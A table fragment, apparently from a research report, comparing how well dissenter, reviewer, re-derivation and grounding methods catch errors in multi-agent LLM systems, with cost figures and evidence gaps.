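| Assigned dissenter | 14 points on hard medical questions, with an agent that could decline to object | Gap: no figures for tokens or time | Weak. Gap: how many right answers a dissenter overturns on routine questions |
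| Reviewer | 3.9–9.5 points on coding tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | 0–25% more money for one critic at the end; 2.0–2.8 times the tokens in a system that checked every action (Sah and colleagues) | Fairly good for code that a critic can run. Gap: research claims that it can't test |
| Independent re-derivation | Agents revising alone scored higher than agents in discussion in all six comparisons, significantly so in at least three (Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 30–45% of the tokens of discussion; a full second derivation costs about as much as the steps it repeats | Moderate for avoiding copied mistakes, with small models only. Gap: the share of false claims it catches in long projects |
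| Grounding | 88% usable results with light claim checking, compared with 32% with self-review (Xie and colleagues) | About two thirds more tokens and time per run than self-review | Good where the checker has a reliable source. Gap: how often real teams have one |
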